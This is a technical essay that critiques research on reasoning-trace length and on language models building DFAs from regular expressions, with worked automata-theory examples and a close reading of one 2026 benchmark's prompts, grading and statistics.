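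The pattern also varies between models. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, collected 450 traces per model on 150 competition problems and sorted each model's traces into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy peaked at 100% in the second shortest group, dropped to 68.9% in the second longest, and recovered to 84.4% in the longest. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen3's curve essentially flat, which understates the drop, but its accuracy clearly doesn't collapse in the longest group. In their view, a long trace is a sign that DeepSeek-R1 is having difficulty with the problem, whereas Qwen3 produces long traces by default.

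The evidence for that contrast is weak. Each group contains only 45 traces and mixes different problems, so the group with the longest traces probably includes many of the hardest problems. The token limit may also have affected the models differently. DeepSeek-R1's longest traces averaged about 4,500 words, which in mathematical text could come close to the stated limit of 8,192 tokens, and a trace cut off at the limit has no answer. Qwen3's longest traces averaged about 8,900 words, which would hardly fit into 8,192 tokens, so the limit can't have applied to them in the same way.

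### Deleting failed branches

Editing the traces is a more direct test. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) first compared traces for the same question across ten reasoning models. Shorter traces were generally more accurate, but the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors more consistently than length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified those branches by turning each trace into a graph and marking the failed attempts. When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the smallest share of failed steps, accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose by roughly 5–13%.

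For the editing experiment, they took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each trace off right after a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. In a second version they deleted the failed branch before the model continued, and in a third they replaced it with a short summary. The continuations reached the right answer this often:

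| Model | Branch edited | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias what the model writes next, even after it has backtracked. For DeepSeek-R1, the harm seems to come mostly from the branch's full text, since summarising the branch helped almost as much as deleting it. For GPT-OSS-120B, however, summarising the first failed branch hardly helped.

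Part of the gain probably comes from testing only traces that ended in a wrong answer. In such a trace, the chance of a correct answer has usually fallen along the way, so returning to almost any earlier point should help on average, and deleting a failed branch does return the model to an earlier point. Making the same edits to traces that ended correctly would show how much of the gain comes from this selection. The experiment is still the best evidence here that long traces can cause errors, though the true effect may be smaller than the table suggests.

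Tree-of-thought programs keep discarded branches out of later calls to the model. If failed branches do cause errors, this gives these programs an advantage over a single long trace, separate from any benefit of the search itself.

### Theories of overthinking

Researchers often call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after it could have answered. To measure this, Zhai and colleagues cut correct traces off after each step, forced the model to answer, and looked for the earliest cut at which the answer was right. On average, 61–93% of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight combinations they tested, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces. This is partly because some problems were easy, and the models might have solved them with no written steps. A parity trace that goes symbol by symbol can't be cut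 short in this way, because the last symbol can still change the answer.

Zhai and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They claim to prove that, under such a reward, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. But their definitions allow a counterexample. A model that keeps trying until it has K successes and then stops will always be right, and it needs only K/p attempts on average. With K = 5 and p = 0.5, that is ten attempts. Their conclusion makes more sense for a model that can't tell whether it has finished, since another attempt might still help and the reward doesn't penalize it. This claim is much narrower, though it may describe many real cases.

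Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive an optimal number of steps in a different way. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error of a direct choice is proportional to N^(2/d), where d is the number of independent dimensions in the input. If the model instead reaches the answer through n smaller choices with N^(1/n) options each, the total error is proportional to n × N^(2/(dn)), which is smallest at n = (2/d) ln N.

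For a million possible answers and d = 4, the best number of steps is about 7. On the same relative scale, the error is 1,000 for a direct choice, 30 with three steps, 19 with seven and 28 with twenty. The first few steps greatly reduce the error because they turn one huge choice into several small ones. After that, each choice is already easy, and further steps mainly add chances to go wrong. Once each choice has fewer than e^(d/2) options, which is about 7 in this example, splitting the choices further increases the error.

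The formula doesn't fit automata. A parity question has two possible answers, so for any d of 2 or more the best number of steps comes out below one, however long the string is. Lee and colleagues found that the best length varies with the run length, which isn't in the formula. The derivation also assumes that similar inputs usually have the same answer. Parity is an extreme exception, since changing any one symbol changes the answer.

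Nadgir and colleagues also varied the trace length of two models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, by changing the prompt. Errors were usually lowest at a medium length, though they acknowledge that this doesn't definitively prove an optimal length exists. They grouped the contest problems given to DeepSeek-V3 in the way that showed the clearest signal, and even then the hardest group had no clear optimum.

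### When the sequence gets long

Written steps can help a great deal on short sequences and very little on long ones. In *Auto-Discovery-Bench*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of the colours of several objects at successive moments and asked which objects had changed colour between each moment and the next. A response counted only if every entry was right. The CoT prompt simply asked the model to include the reason for its answer. These are the scores of two 2024 models, first with direct answering and then with CoT:

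| Moments in the table | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | Qwen2.5-72B, direct | Qwen2.5-72B, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 99% | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 13% | 100% | 1% | 31% |
| 10 | 0% | 91% | 0% | 30% |
| 15 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The larger number of entries in longer tables explains only part of the fall. Ten moments require nine comparisons, so a score of 91% corresponds to about 99% accuracy on each. At that rate GPT-4o would have scored about 86% with fifteen moments, but it scored 28%. Each comparison had become less reliable, much as in the long last-letter lists of 2022. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the task as state tracking, but each comparison involves only two neighbouring rows, so the model doesn't have to carry a state forward. The fall therefore can't come from the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem addresses. It more likely comes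 from losing track of the position in a long input or output.

Models from late 2026 can handle far longer sequences, though not reliably. *Learning to Read Events* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in a series of room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. A model that averaged one uncorrected mistake per 1,000 events would have less than a 1% chance of getting through all five documents without one, so the three successful models probably make mistakes much less often.

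*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tests Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models on sequences of up to 64,000 changes. All four did well when variables only received new values, which covers levels 1 and 2. On levels 3 and 4 they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An idealised transformer can solve level 3 even without written steps, so the theoretical limit doesn't explain the failures there. Writing down every state is a safe method in theory, but at ten tokens per line, a trace of 5,000 changes would take 50,000 tokens, and one of 64,000 changes would take 640,000.

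## Building an automaton: how the intermediate structures grow

A model that must build an automaton, rather than follow one, has to write out every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the description. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) had language models turn regular expressions into DFAs and attributed some of the failures to a "state explosion" in an intermediate machine. Judging that explanation requires knowing which machine grows and by how much.

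### Expressions and machines

A regular expression describes a set of strings, which computer scientists call a language. The smallest expressions are single letters, ε for the empty string, and ∅ for the language that contains no strings at all. Larger ones come from three operations:

- The union r + s (often written r | s) describes every string that r or s describes.
- The concatenation rs describes a string from r followed by a string from s.
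- The Kleene star r* describes any number of strings from r in a row, including none. They need not be the same string, so (a+b)* describes every string of a's and b's.

For example, b(a+b)*ab describes the strings that start with b and end in ab.

In a DFA, every state has exactly one arrow for each letter. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several arrows for the same letter, or none, so one string can follow several paths. The NFA accepts the string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Some NFAs also have ε-arrows, which the machine can follow without reading a letter.

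Two finite automata are equivalent if they accept exactly the same strings. Rabin and Scott (1959), who introduced nondeterministic automata, showed that an algorithm can always decide equivalence. Two DFAs are equivalent unless running them side by side on the same input can lead to a pair of states where only one accepts. If the DFAs have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs to check.

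### Eight states to remember three letters

The standard example of exponential growth is the language "the n-th letter from the end is a". For n = 3, the expression (a+b)*a(a+b)(a+b) describes it, and an NFA needs only four states, numbered 0 to 3. State 0 loops on both letters. On an a, the machine may also move from 0 to 1, guessing that this a is the third letter from the end. Any letter then leads from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. State 3 is the only accepting state and has no outgoing arrows, so a wrong guess cannot lead to acceptance. For general n, the same design takes n + 1 states.

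A DFA cannot guess. The subset construction therefore keeps track of every state the NFA could be in, and turns each such set into one state of the DFA. It begins with {0}. On an a, the NFA can stay in 0 or move to 1, which gives {0, 1}. From there, a b leads from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 2, which gives {0, 2}. Continuing until no new sets appear produces eight:

| Set | After an a | After a b | Last three letters |
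|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0, 1} | {0} | bbb |
| {0, 1} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | bba |
| {0, 2} | {0, 1, 3} | {0, 3} | bab |
| {0, 3} | {0, 1} | {0} | abb |
| {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 2, 3} | baa |
| {0, 1, 3} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | aba |
| {0, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 3} | {0, 3} | aab |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 2, 3} | aaa |

The four sets that contain 3 accept. As the last column shows, each set records which of the last three letters were a's. (Before three letters have arrived, the missing ones count as b's.)

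No DFA with fewer states recognizes the same language. *DFA can be exponentially larger than equivalent NFA* (Malkin, 2018) proves this by showing that any two different strings of length n must lead to different states. For example, aba and abb differ in their third letter. If both led to the same state, then appending bb to each would also lead to the same state, but only ababb has an a in third place from the end; abbbb does not. The same argument works for any two of the eight three-letter strings, so the DFA needs at least eight states, or 2ⁿ in general.

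### Which machine explodes

Nobody has to design the NFA by hand. Thompson, in *Regular Expression Search Algorithm*, described a compiler that turned expressions into search programs in 1968, and the method that now bears Thompson's name builds an NFA out of small parts. Each letter becomes a two-state machine. A union puts two machines in parallel, a concatenation puts them in series, and a star adds a loop, with ε-arrows as the connections. In the usual textbook version, every letter, union and star adds two states. The expression for "the n-th symbol from the end is a" has 2n + 1 letters, n unions and one star, so Thompson's machine has 6n + 4 states:

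| n | NFA designed by hand | Thompson's NFA | Smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 40 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 124 | 1,048,576 |

For small n, Thompson's machine is larger than the DFA built from it, but its size grows only in proportion to the expression's length. Gruber and Holzer (2014), in *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back*, report that an optimised version needs at most about 4.4 states and arrows, counted together, per letter of the expression. The machine can grow large only if the expression is long, although Shelat and colleagues write that for deeply nested expressions "the intermediate ε-NFA grows rapidly in size". The exponential growth comes one stage later, when the subset construction makes the machine deterministic.

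Many of their expressions may well be long, because they generated 120 of their problems from random NFAs with five to eight states by eliminating the states one at a time until only an expression was left. For an NFA with n states, Gruber and Holzer give an upper limit of 4ⁿ letters in the expression for each letter of the alphabet, which is 131,072 for eight states and two letters. The length also depends heavily on the order of elimination. In their example, a buffer holds at most six packets, a adds a packet and b removes one, and the language contains all sequences that leave the buffer empty. One order gives an expression with 12 letters and another gives one with 40, so a long expression can describe a simple language. The DFA has a much lower size limit. An NFA with eight states has only 2⁸ = 256 sets of states, so none of these 120 problems needs a DFA with more than 256 states.

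If only the expression is known, the limit is higher. The long-standing upper bound for an expression with m letters was 2ᵐ + 1 states. Martynova and Okhotin (2025), in *From regular expressions to deterministic finite automata*, proved that the true worst case is close to 2^(m/2), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Their proof uses a more economical NFA than Thompson's, with one state for each letter in the expression and one for the start. For b(a+b)*ab, number the letters from left to right:

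```
b1 (a2 + b3)* a4 b5
```

The machine is in state 4, for example, if the last letter it read was the a numbered 4. After reading an a, it can therefore only be in states that belong to an a, and likewise for b. If half the letters are a's and half are b's, each letter allows at most 2^(m/2) sets of states. If one letter is much more common, long runs of it produce comparatively few different sets, by a separate argument. The textbook example has m = 2n + 1 letters and needs 2^((m−1)/2) states, so for long expressions the leading term of its exponent is near the worst case.

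### Merging states that behave alike

The subset construction turns the numbered machine for b(a+b)*ab into six states:

| Set | After an a | After a b |
|---|---|---|
| {0}, the start | { } | {1} |
| { } | { } | { } |
| {1} | {2, 4} | {3} |
| {3} | {2, 4} | {3} |
| {2, 4} | {2, 4} | {3, 5} |
| {3, 5}, accepting | {2, 4} | {3} |

The empty set is a dead end for strings that start with a. One of the six states is unnecessary, because {1} and {3} lead to the same states and neither accepts. Minimisation finds such duplicates by starting with two groups, accepting and non-accepting, and splitting a group whenever the same letter takes two of its members to different groups. Here {2, 4} separates first, because it is the only state from which reading b leads to an accepting state. Next {1} and {3} separate from the start and the dead end, because reading a takes them to {2, 4}. The start then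 separates from the dead end, while {1} and {3} stay together. The result is the smallest DFA for the language, which has five states and is unique apart from the names of its states.

### The same language by derivatives

A method that Janusz Brzozowski published in 1964 skips the NFA altogether. Owens, Reppy and Turon, in *Regular-expression derivatives reexamined*, set out the rules. The derivative of an expression by a letter describes what may still follow after that letter. Writing ∂ₐ for the derivative by a:

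- ∂ₐ a = ε, while ∂ₐ b, ∂ₐ ε and ∂ₐ ∅ are all ∅.
- ∂ₐ(r + s) = ∂ₐ r + ∂ₐ s.
- ∂ₐ(rs) = (∂ₐ r)s, plus ∂ₐ s if r can be empty.
- ∂ₐ(r*) = (∂ₐ r)r*.

Each different derivative becomes a state. A state accepts if its expression allows the empty string, since nothing more has to follow.

Let R stand for (a+b)*ab, so that the whole expression is bR. It has to start with b, so an a leaves ∅ and a b leaves R. If an a comes next, it may belong to the starred part, which leaves R again, or it may be the a of the final ab, which leaves only b. The derivative is therefore R + b. After a further b, the remaining expression is R + ε. The full table is:

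| State | After an a | After a b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bR | ∅ | R | No |
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | No |
| R | R + b | R | No |
| R + b | R + b | R + ε | No |
| R + ε | R + b | R | Yes |

These are the same five states that minimisation produced, but this time no duplicate state appeared because both copies have the same expression, R.

That works only if the model or program detects when two expressions are equal. Applied strictly, the rules give R + ∅ as the derivative of R by b. Someone who forgets that adding ∅ changes nothing will treat R + ∅ as a new state, whose own derivative is R + ∅ + ∅. The process then stops with one spurious state if duplicate terms are merged, and otherwise never stops. Berry and Sethi give the example a*(aa)*, which keeps producing new derivatives unless the order, grouping and repetition of terms in a union are ignored. With those three simplifications it produces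 three different expressions, but all of them describe the language a*, which needs only one state if a is the only letter.

Owens and colleagues report that the three simplifications alone lead to very large machines. With a fuller set of rules, including r + ∅ = r, their program found the smallest DFA in 15 of 17 test cases. In the other two, its DFA was 4% and 39% too large. A test that recognises every pair of equal expressions would always give the smallest machine but can be very slow. An earlier system they cite took 18 minutes on one of those two cases, where the smallest DFA has 106 states. Their own program built a 147-state DFA for it in less than a second, even with minimisation included. For a language model too, it may be easier to tolerate some duplicates and merge them at the end.

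### Harmless slips and fatal ones

Spurious states make a DFA larger but not wrong. If the state R + ∅ has the same transitions as R, the DFA still accepts and rejects the same strings, and an unreachable state affects no string at all. Shelat and colleagues say that redundant and unreachable states "further invalidate the answer", although their grading does not require the smallest DFA. The main problem is that each extra state adds transitions that can be wrong.

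Some mistakes do change the language. Shelat and colleagues report that models often replaced the ε in R + ε with (a+b)*. The resulting expression describes every string, so a DFA that uses it accepts any continuation from that point, and therefore every string that starts with b and later contains ab. The shortest strings it wrongly accepts are baba and babb, which don't end in ab.

One of the published answers lists the five derivatives the model used. It contains this error and an earlier one, where the model wrote bR + (a+b)*b instead of R + b. Every string in bR already ends in b, so the whole expression matches exactly the strings that end in b. Even with the correct ε, a machine that used this expression after reading "ba" would accept babb. The correct expression there is only a few symbols long, so the size of the intermediate structure can't explain this failure.

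The methods differ in what a model has to keep track of and in how far a mistake travels:

| Method | What the model must track | What it writes on the way | How a slip spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's method, then subsets | All states active at once, including those behind ε-arrows | A small NFA, then one set for every DFA state | A state missing from one set can also be missing from the sets that follow |
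| Derivatives | Whether each new expression equals an earlier one | One expression for every DFA state | A wrong expression passes its error on to its derivatives |
| Minimisation | Which states no string can tell apart | A complete DFA, then groups of states | Errors in the first DFA remain, and a wrong merger changes the language |
| Direct design | What each state means | A short description of each state | A misreading gives a tidy DFA for the wrong language |

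Direct design is the riskiest of these if the expression is hard to read, and by far the shortest if it isn't. Shelat and colleagues use the following as their worked example of a generated problem:

```
b*a(a+ba)*bb(a+b)*  +  b*bb*a(a+b)*
```

The expression describes strings that start with b and contain an a, or start with a and contain bb. Five states are enough to recognize them: nothing read yet, only b's so far, started with a and last read an a, started with a and last read a b, and condition met. Thompson's method would start with more than 40 states.

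### How long the table gets

Shelat and colleagues asked for each DFA as JSON, a text format in which a line such as `"q0": {"a": "q1", "b": "q0"}` gives the two transitions of one state. The answer also lists all the states and, separately, the accepting ones. A reasonable guess is 30 tokens per state. The third column below covers the working for "the n-th symbol from the end is a", with the NFA designed by hand and every set written out in full. Both token columns are estimates, and the real numbers depend on the model's tokenizer and on the layout. The last column uses the same rough 99% accuracy per step as the earlier estimate for move lists:

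| States | Answer in JSON (tokens) | Subset construction (tokens) | Chance of a perfect table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 500 | about 450 | 72% |
| 64 | about 1,900 | about 2,200 | 28% |
| 256 | about 7,700 | about 10,000 | 0.6% |

Starting from Thompson's NFA would make the working about four times as long, because each set would contain many more states. For 256 states, the working would take roughly 40,000 tokens. That is long, but the increase is a constant factor on top of the exponential growth, and the reasoning models of 2026 can write traces of that length. The limit on the answer is stricter. Shelat and colleagues allowed 4,000 output tokens, enough for about 130 states in this format, so a 256-state table would not fit even if the model had computed it correctly.

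Some large transition tables have a short description. For "the n-th symbol from the end is a", the states can be numbered from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. From state s, an a leads to 2s + 1 and a b leads to 2s, both modulo 2ⁿ, and the upper half of the states accept. For n = 3, the DFAs from GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 that Shelat and colleagues publish follow this numbering exactly. A model that has found the rule doesn't need the subset construction and could describe the 1,024 states for n = 10 in one line. But if the grader accepts only the full table, the model would still have to write about 30,000 tokens.

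## The 2026 automaton experiment: what its prompts tested

In January 2026, Shelat and colleagues published a benchmark to test whether language models can construct a DFA for an unfamiliar language or mainly recall textbook solutions. They also compared several prompts and reported that CoT lowered accuracy for all three models, while ToT raised it for two. But the "CoT" prompts in their appendix forbid the models to write any steps, and their "ToT" program contains no search, so we can learn very little about either method from these scores. The gap between familiar and new problems is much better evidence, though it has more than one possible cause.

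### 90 familiar problems and 180 new ones

The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. All three answered 50 factual questions about automata correctly. For the familiar construction problems, Shelat and colleagues collected 90 exercises with solutions published online, using conditions such as "ends with ab" or "has an even number of a's".

Sixty of the new problems were written by hand, usually by combining several conditions. In one, the last digit of a binary string has to be 1 exactly when an odd number of its first three digits are 1s. Others are stories, such as ones about a chess opening or a juice factory, and these aren't always precise enough for exact grading. The juice problem defines sweet juice as mango plus grape and calls for the strings that make up a flavour, but it doesn't specify whether the order of the syrups matters or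 whether a syrup can appear twice.

The other 120 problems come from random NFAs. Each state of the NFA gets an equation that describes the strings leading to it, and Arden's theorem solves the equations. According to the theorem, if R = Q + RP and P doesn't contain the empty string, then R = QP*. In other words, if every string in R is either in Q or extends a shorter string in R by a piece from P, then R consists of a string from Q followed by any number of pieces from P. In the worked example, the first three equations are:

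```
q0 = ε + q0 b
q1 = q0 a + q1 a + q2 a
q2 = q1 b
```

The theorem turns the first line into q0 = b*. Replacing q2 with q1 b in the second line gives q1 = b*a + q1(a + ba), so q1 = b*a(a + ba)*. Continuing through the remaining states gives the long expression from the previous section, which needs only five states. The method produces expressions that are unlikely to appear in textbooks, and a program can compute the correct DFA from the same NFA.

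### The reported scores

| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, direct | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, direct | 20.67% | 59.12% | 29.33% |
| New, "CoT" | 16.67% | 51.90% | 23.33% |
| New, "CoT" with one example | 19.33% | 55.87% | 28.10% |
| New, "ToT" | 24.10% | no score | 54.00% |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the "CoT" drop to explicit steps, which they say increase the "effective state-space complexity" and amplify early misreadings of the expression. The number of states in the smallest DFA depends only on the language, so a prompt can't change it. Writing out a long construction gives a model more chances to make mistakes, but that can explain the drop only if the models wrote one.

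### Prompts that forbid written steps

The direct prompt tells the model to output a DFA in JSON, without explanations or intermediate steps. The "CoT" prompt tells the model to think step by step "internally" but output only the JSON. The paper describes the one-example version as including a reasoning trace, but the printed example contains only the expression (a|b)* and its one-state DFA.

The program that sent the requests also adds a general instruction to reason internally as needed. Shelat and colleagues write that they used this program for all their prompting strategies, so the direct condition probably included that instruction too.

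An instruction to think internally adds no steps for a model without hidden reasoning, because everything the model writes is part of its answer. Such a model answers directly in both conditions, while a model with hidden reasoning can write steps in both. The experiment therefore compares two wordings of the same request. Most of the prompts also require short state names like q0 and q1, so a model can't use the names to note what each state means.

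The prompts differ in whether the model may give up. The "CoT" prompt lets it return an error message, "cannot_construct", instead of a DFA. The one-example prompt allows this but discourages it, and the direct prompt doesn't mention it. The "ToT" prompt for direct design asks for a compact DFA even if the construction is difficult. Accuracy rises in this order for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and across Grok's three scores.

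The program accepts the error message as valid JSON and doesn't retry, so returning it counts as a failure. The "CoT" drops correspond to about 7, 13 and 11 problems out of 180. If the models returned the error message on that many problems they would otherwise have solved, that would fully explain the drops. Shelat and colleagues don't report how often the models returned it.

### Hidden reasoning and the token limit

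In their list of settings, Shelat and colleagues describe the control for reasoning as "not exposed" for all three models. Two of the three did have one, and the program left it at its default:

| Model | Default reasoning | Available settings | Direct score, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | None | None, low, medium or high | 20.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model decides how much | 0 to 24,576 tokens | 29.33% |
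| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning version | Always on | No effort setting | 59.12% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1*, which explains that the model uses no reasoning tokens at the setting "none". Willison (2025) reported the same default in *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers* on the day the model became available to developers. The setting may not have worked in every case. In a forum post, *Reasoning_effort: "none" is not being respected*, a user describes eight empty GPT-5.1 responses that consumed 800 reasoning tokens despite that setting.

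The Gemini settings are from Google's *Gemini thinking*. xAI offered separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok, and Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* confirms that the reasoning version has no effort setting. In Google Cloud's sample response to the question "Who are you?", Grok used 124 tokens for reasoning and 50 for the answer.

If the default held, GPT-5.1 wrote complete transition tables without any intermediate steps. In that case, its 20.67% score doesn't measure how well it could do with written steps. The direct scores also rise with the amount of reasoning each model does by default. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in many other ways, but it gives little reason to think that reasoning is harmful on these problems.

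GPT-5.1 would have suited a real test of CoT because its reasoning can be set to "none". At that setting, the experimenters could have forbidden written steps in one condition and allowed them before the JSON in the other. OpenAI reports that prompting GPT-5.1 to think carefully can improve accuracy with reasoning off, although its example is about using software tools, not automata.

The limit of 4,000 output tokens is a further problem for the two reasoning models because hidden reasoning can use it up. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer shows a response from Gemini 2.5 Pro that hit a limit of 100 tokens and contained no text. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast* lists a low token limit as the likely cause when Grok doesn't respond.

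By the estimates in the previous section, a 64-state DFA takes about 1,900 tokens for the table and 2,200 for a concise subset construction, which together exceed the limit. The program recorded why each response ended, so Shelat and colleagues could have reported how many of the failures were unfinished answers.

### Four calls instead of a tree

In the "ToT" condition, the program sends four separate requests for each problem, each naming one construction method (direct design, minimisation, derivatives or Thompson's method). Each call returns a complete DFA and has no access to the other calls' results. This is closer to four independent attempts than to tree search, because nothing rates, discards or revisits a partial solution.

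The published program saves the four answers separately, and Shelat and colleagues don't explain how they combined them into one score. If a problem counted as solved when any of the four answers was right, the score is best-of-4. Gemini's direct accuracy was 29.33%, so four independent attempts at that accuracy would include at least one correct answer on about 75% of the problems (1 − 0.7067⁴). The same calculation gives about 60% for GPT-5.1.

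The reported 54.00% and 24.10% are both lower. That is plausible for best of 4, because when one attempt at a hard problem fails, the others tend to fail too, as GPT-4's 100 chains did in the Game of 24. Gemini's gain of almost 25 points could then come entirely from having more attempts. GPT-5.1 would have gained so little because it failed on nearly the same problems with every method.

If the scores are instead averages over the four methods, naming a method nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy, which would be remarkable for a change of wording. Sending the direct prompt four times and scoring the answers the same way would have distinguished these explanations.

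Grok has no "ToT" score because it often exceeded the 120-second time limit per call. This is puzzling, since each call is a single request much like the others. Perhaps the request to follow a particular construction made Grok reason for longer. Shelat and colleagues write in their limitations section that they treated timeouts as failed attempts, but then Grok should have a low score rather than none.

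### Small differences and odd percentages

Even taken at face value, the "CoT" drops are small: 4.0 points for GPT-5.1, 7.2 for Grok and 6.0 for Gemini. If the conditions are treated as separate samples of 180 problems, the standard errors of these differences (roughly, how large they would typically be by chance alone) are 4.1, 5.2 and 4.6 points, so none of the drops reaches 1.5 standard errors.

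But all three differences go in the same direction. Their sum is about 2.1 standard errors if the models' results are independent, which isn't quite true because all three models were given the same problems. A small real effect is therefore possible. A paired comparison would be more sensitive because it would count the problems that one prompt solved and the other missed, but the paper doesn't include one.

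Many of the percentages also don't match the number of problems. Of the 11 scores on new problems, only 16.67% and 23.33% correspond to a whole number out of 180. For example, GPT-5.1's direct score is 20.67%, but 37 correct answers would give 20.56% and 38 would give 21.11%. Six of the 11 scores, including the 20.67%, would fit a total of 150. Grok's 55.87% would fit 100 out of 179.

None of the three scores on familiar problems equals a whole number out of 90. The simplest fractions that give them are 16/19, 17/19 and 17/20. The models may not have completed every problem, or the scores may be averages of several runs. Without the underlying counts, the standard errors above are only estimates.

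### Checking a DFA with a sample of strings

A DFA counted as correct only if it passed an automatic test and an inspection by at least two reviewers. The test compared the DFA with the original expression on every string of up to six letters and on 2,000 random strings of up to 15 letters. For a two-letter alphabet, the test covered all 127 strings of up to six letters but only about 3% of the 65,408 strings with 7 to 15 letters.

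If two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, they disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 letters. The check of all strings up to six letters is therefore conclusive only if the two machines have at most eight states in total. Shelat and colleagues classify a generated problem as hard when its smallest DFA has 13 or more states.

Suppose the task is to accept exactly the strings whose length is a multiple of 16, which takes 16 states. A two-state DFA that accepts only the empty string would pass every automatic test, because the shortest string it gets wrong has 16 letters. The reviewers would presumably notice an error this crude, but a single wrong transition in a large table would be much harder to spot.

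Shelat and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't a proof and describe equivalence as "undecidable via finite testing alone". But the pair-by-pair comparison from the previous section is exact, and the experimenters already had correct DFAs to compare against. Even two machines with 256 states each have only 65,536 pairs to check, which takes a computer almost no time.

The sampling can only make scores too high, so it doesn't explain the low scores on new problems. The inspection could make scores too low, because the reviewers also judged whether the states had a meaningful role, and a DFA can accept the right language even if its states don't. The published checker works on problems stated in words only if someone first translates them into regular expressions, and misreading a problem while translating it would affect the grading.

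### Hints about a machine the model can't see

When a model failed a problem under the direct prompt, Shelat and colleagues gave it up to three hints. The first lists strings that its DFA wrongly accepts or rejects. The next describes the kind of mistake, and the last discloses the specific error. These are the shares of the failed problems that each hint resolved:

| Model | Difficulty | Solved after hint 1 | After hint 2 | After hint 3 | Never solved |
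|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Easy | 60.13% | 15.50% | 24.37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Medium | 10.13% | 16.10% | 36.17% | 37.60% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hard | 30.76% | 15.38% | 0% | 53.86% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Easy | 85.25% | 14.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Medium | 39.20% | 27.67% | 13.33% | 19.80% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Hard | 52.93% | 7.83% | 0% | 39.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Easy | 57.45% | 42.55% | 0% | 0% |
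| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Medium | 49.13% | 12.47% | 12.37% | 26.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hard | 31.79% | 6.88% | 16.31% | 45.02% |

The paper concludes that hints help models correct shallow errors but not errors in an automaton's overall structure. However, each call started a new conversation, and the printed hints repeat the problem without including the model's previous DFA. One hint refers to "the DFA you previously constructed" and lists ba, bba and baa as strings that it wrongly rejects. Without seeing that DFA, the model can only build a new one, using the three strings as extra examples.

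The protocol therefore measures how often a fresh attempt with more information succeeds, not self-correction. No control group got further attempts without hints. The first hint resolved a larger share of hard failures than of medium ones for both GPT-5.1 and Grok, so recovery doesn't simply get worse with difficulty.

These percentages have the same problem as the main scores. Grok's 85.25% would fit 52 out of 61 problems and Gemini's 57.45% would fit 27 out of 47, but the benchmark has only 41 easy new problems. The difficulty labels are uncertain too. According to the appendix, a program sorted the generated expressions into thirds by a complexity score, which would make at least 40 of the 120 easy, but the paper lists only 26.

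### Almost the right language

The individual mistakes are more informative than the hint scores. Shelat and colleagues examined more than 500 incorrect DFAs and describe six recurring problems:

- ignoring a Kleene star
- computing derivatives incorrectly
- minimising a DFA that was already wrong
- accepting strings outside the language
- losing a condition when joining two expressions
- adding redundant or unreachable states (harmless in itself)

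The paper gives no figures for how common each problem was.

Several of the wrong DFAs come from an interpretation that is simple and nearly right. For example, a model took a*(a+b)(a+b)*a to mean "ends in a", when it describes the strings of at least two letters that end in a. The two languages differ only by the string "a", but under exact grading the whole DFA is wrong.

A longer example has 28 letters:

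```
((a|b)*(aa*bb* | b(b|ab)*aaa*bb*)(aa*bb*)* | (a|b)*b(b|ab)*a)aa*
```

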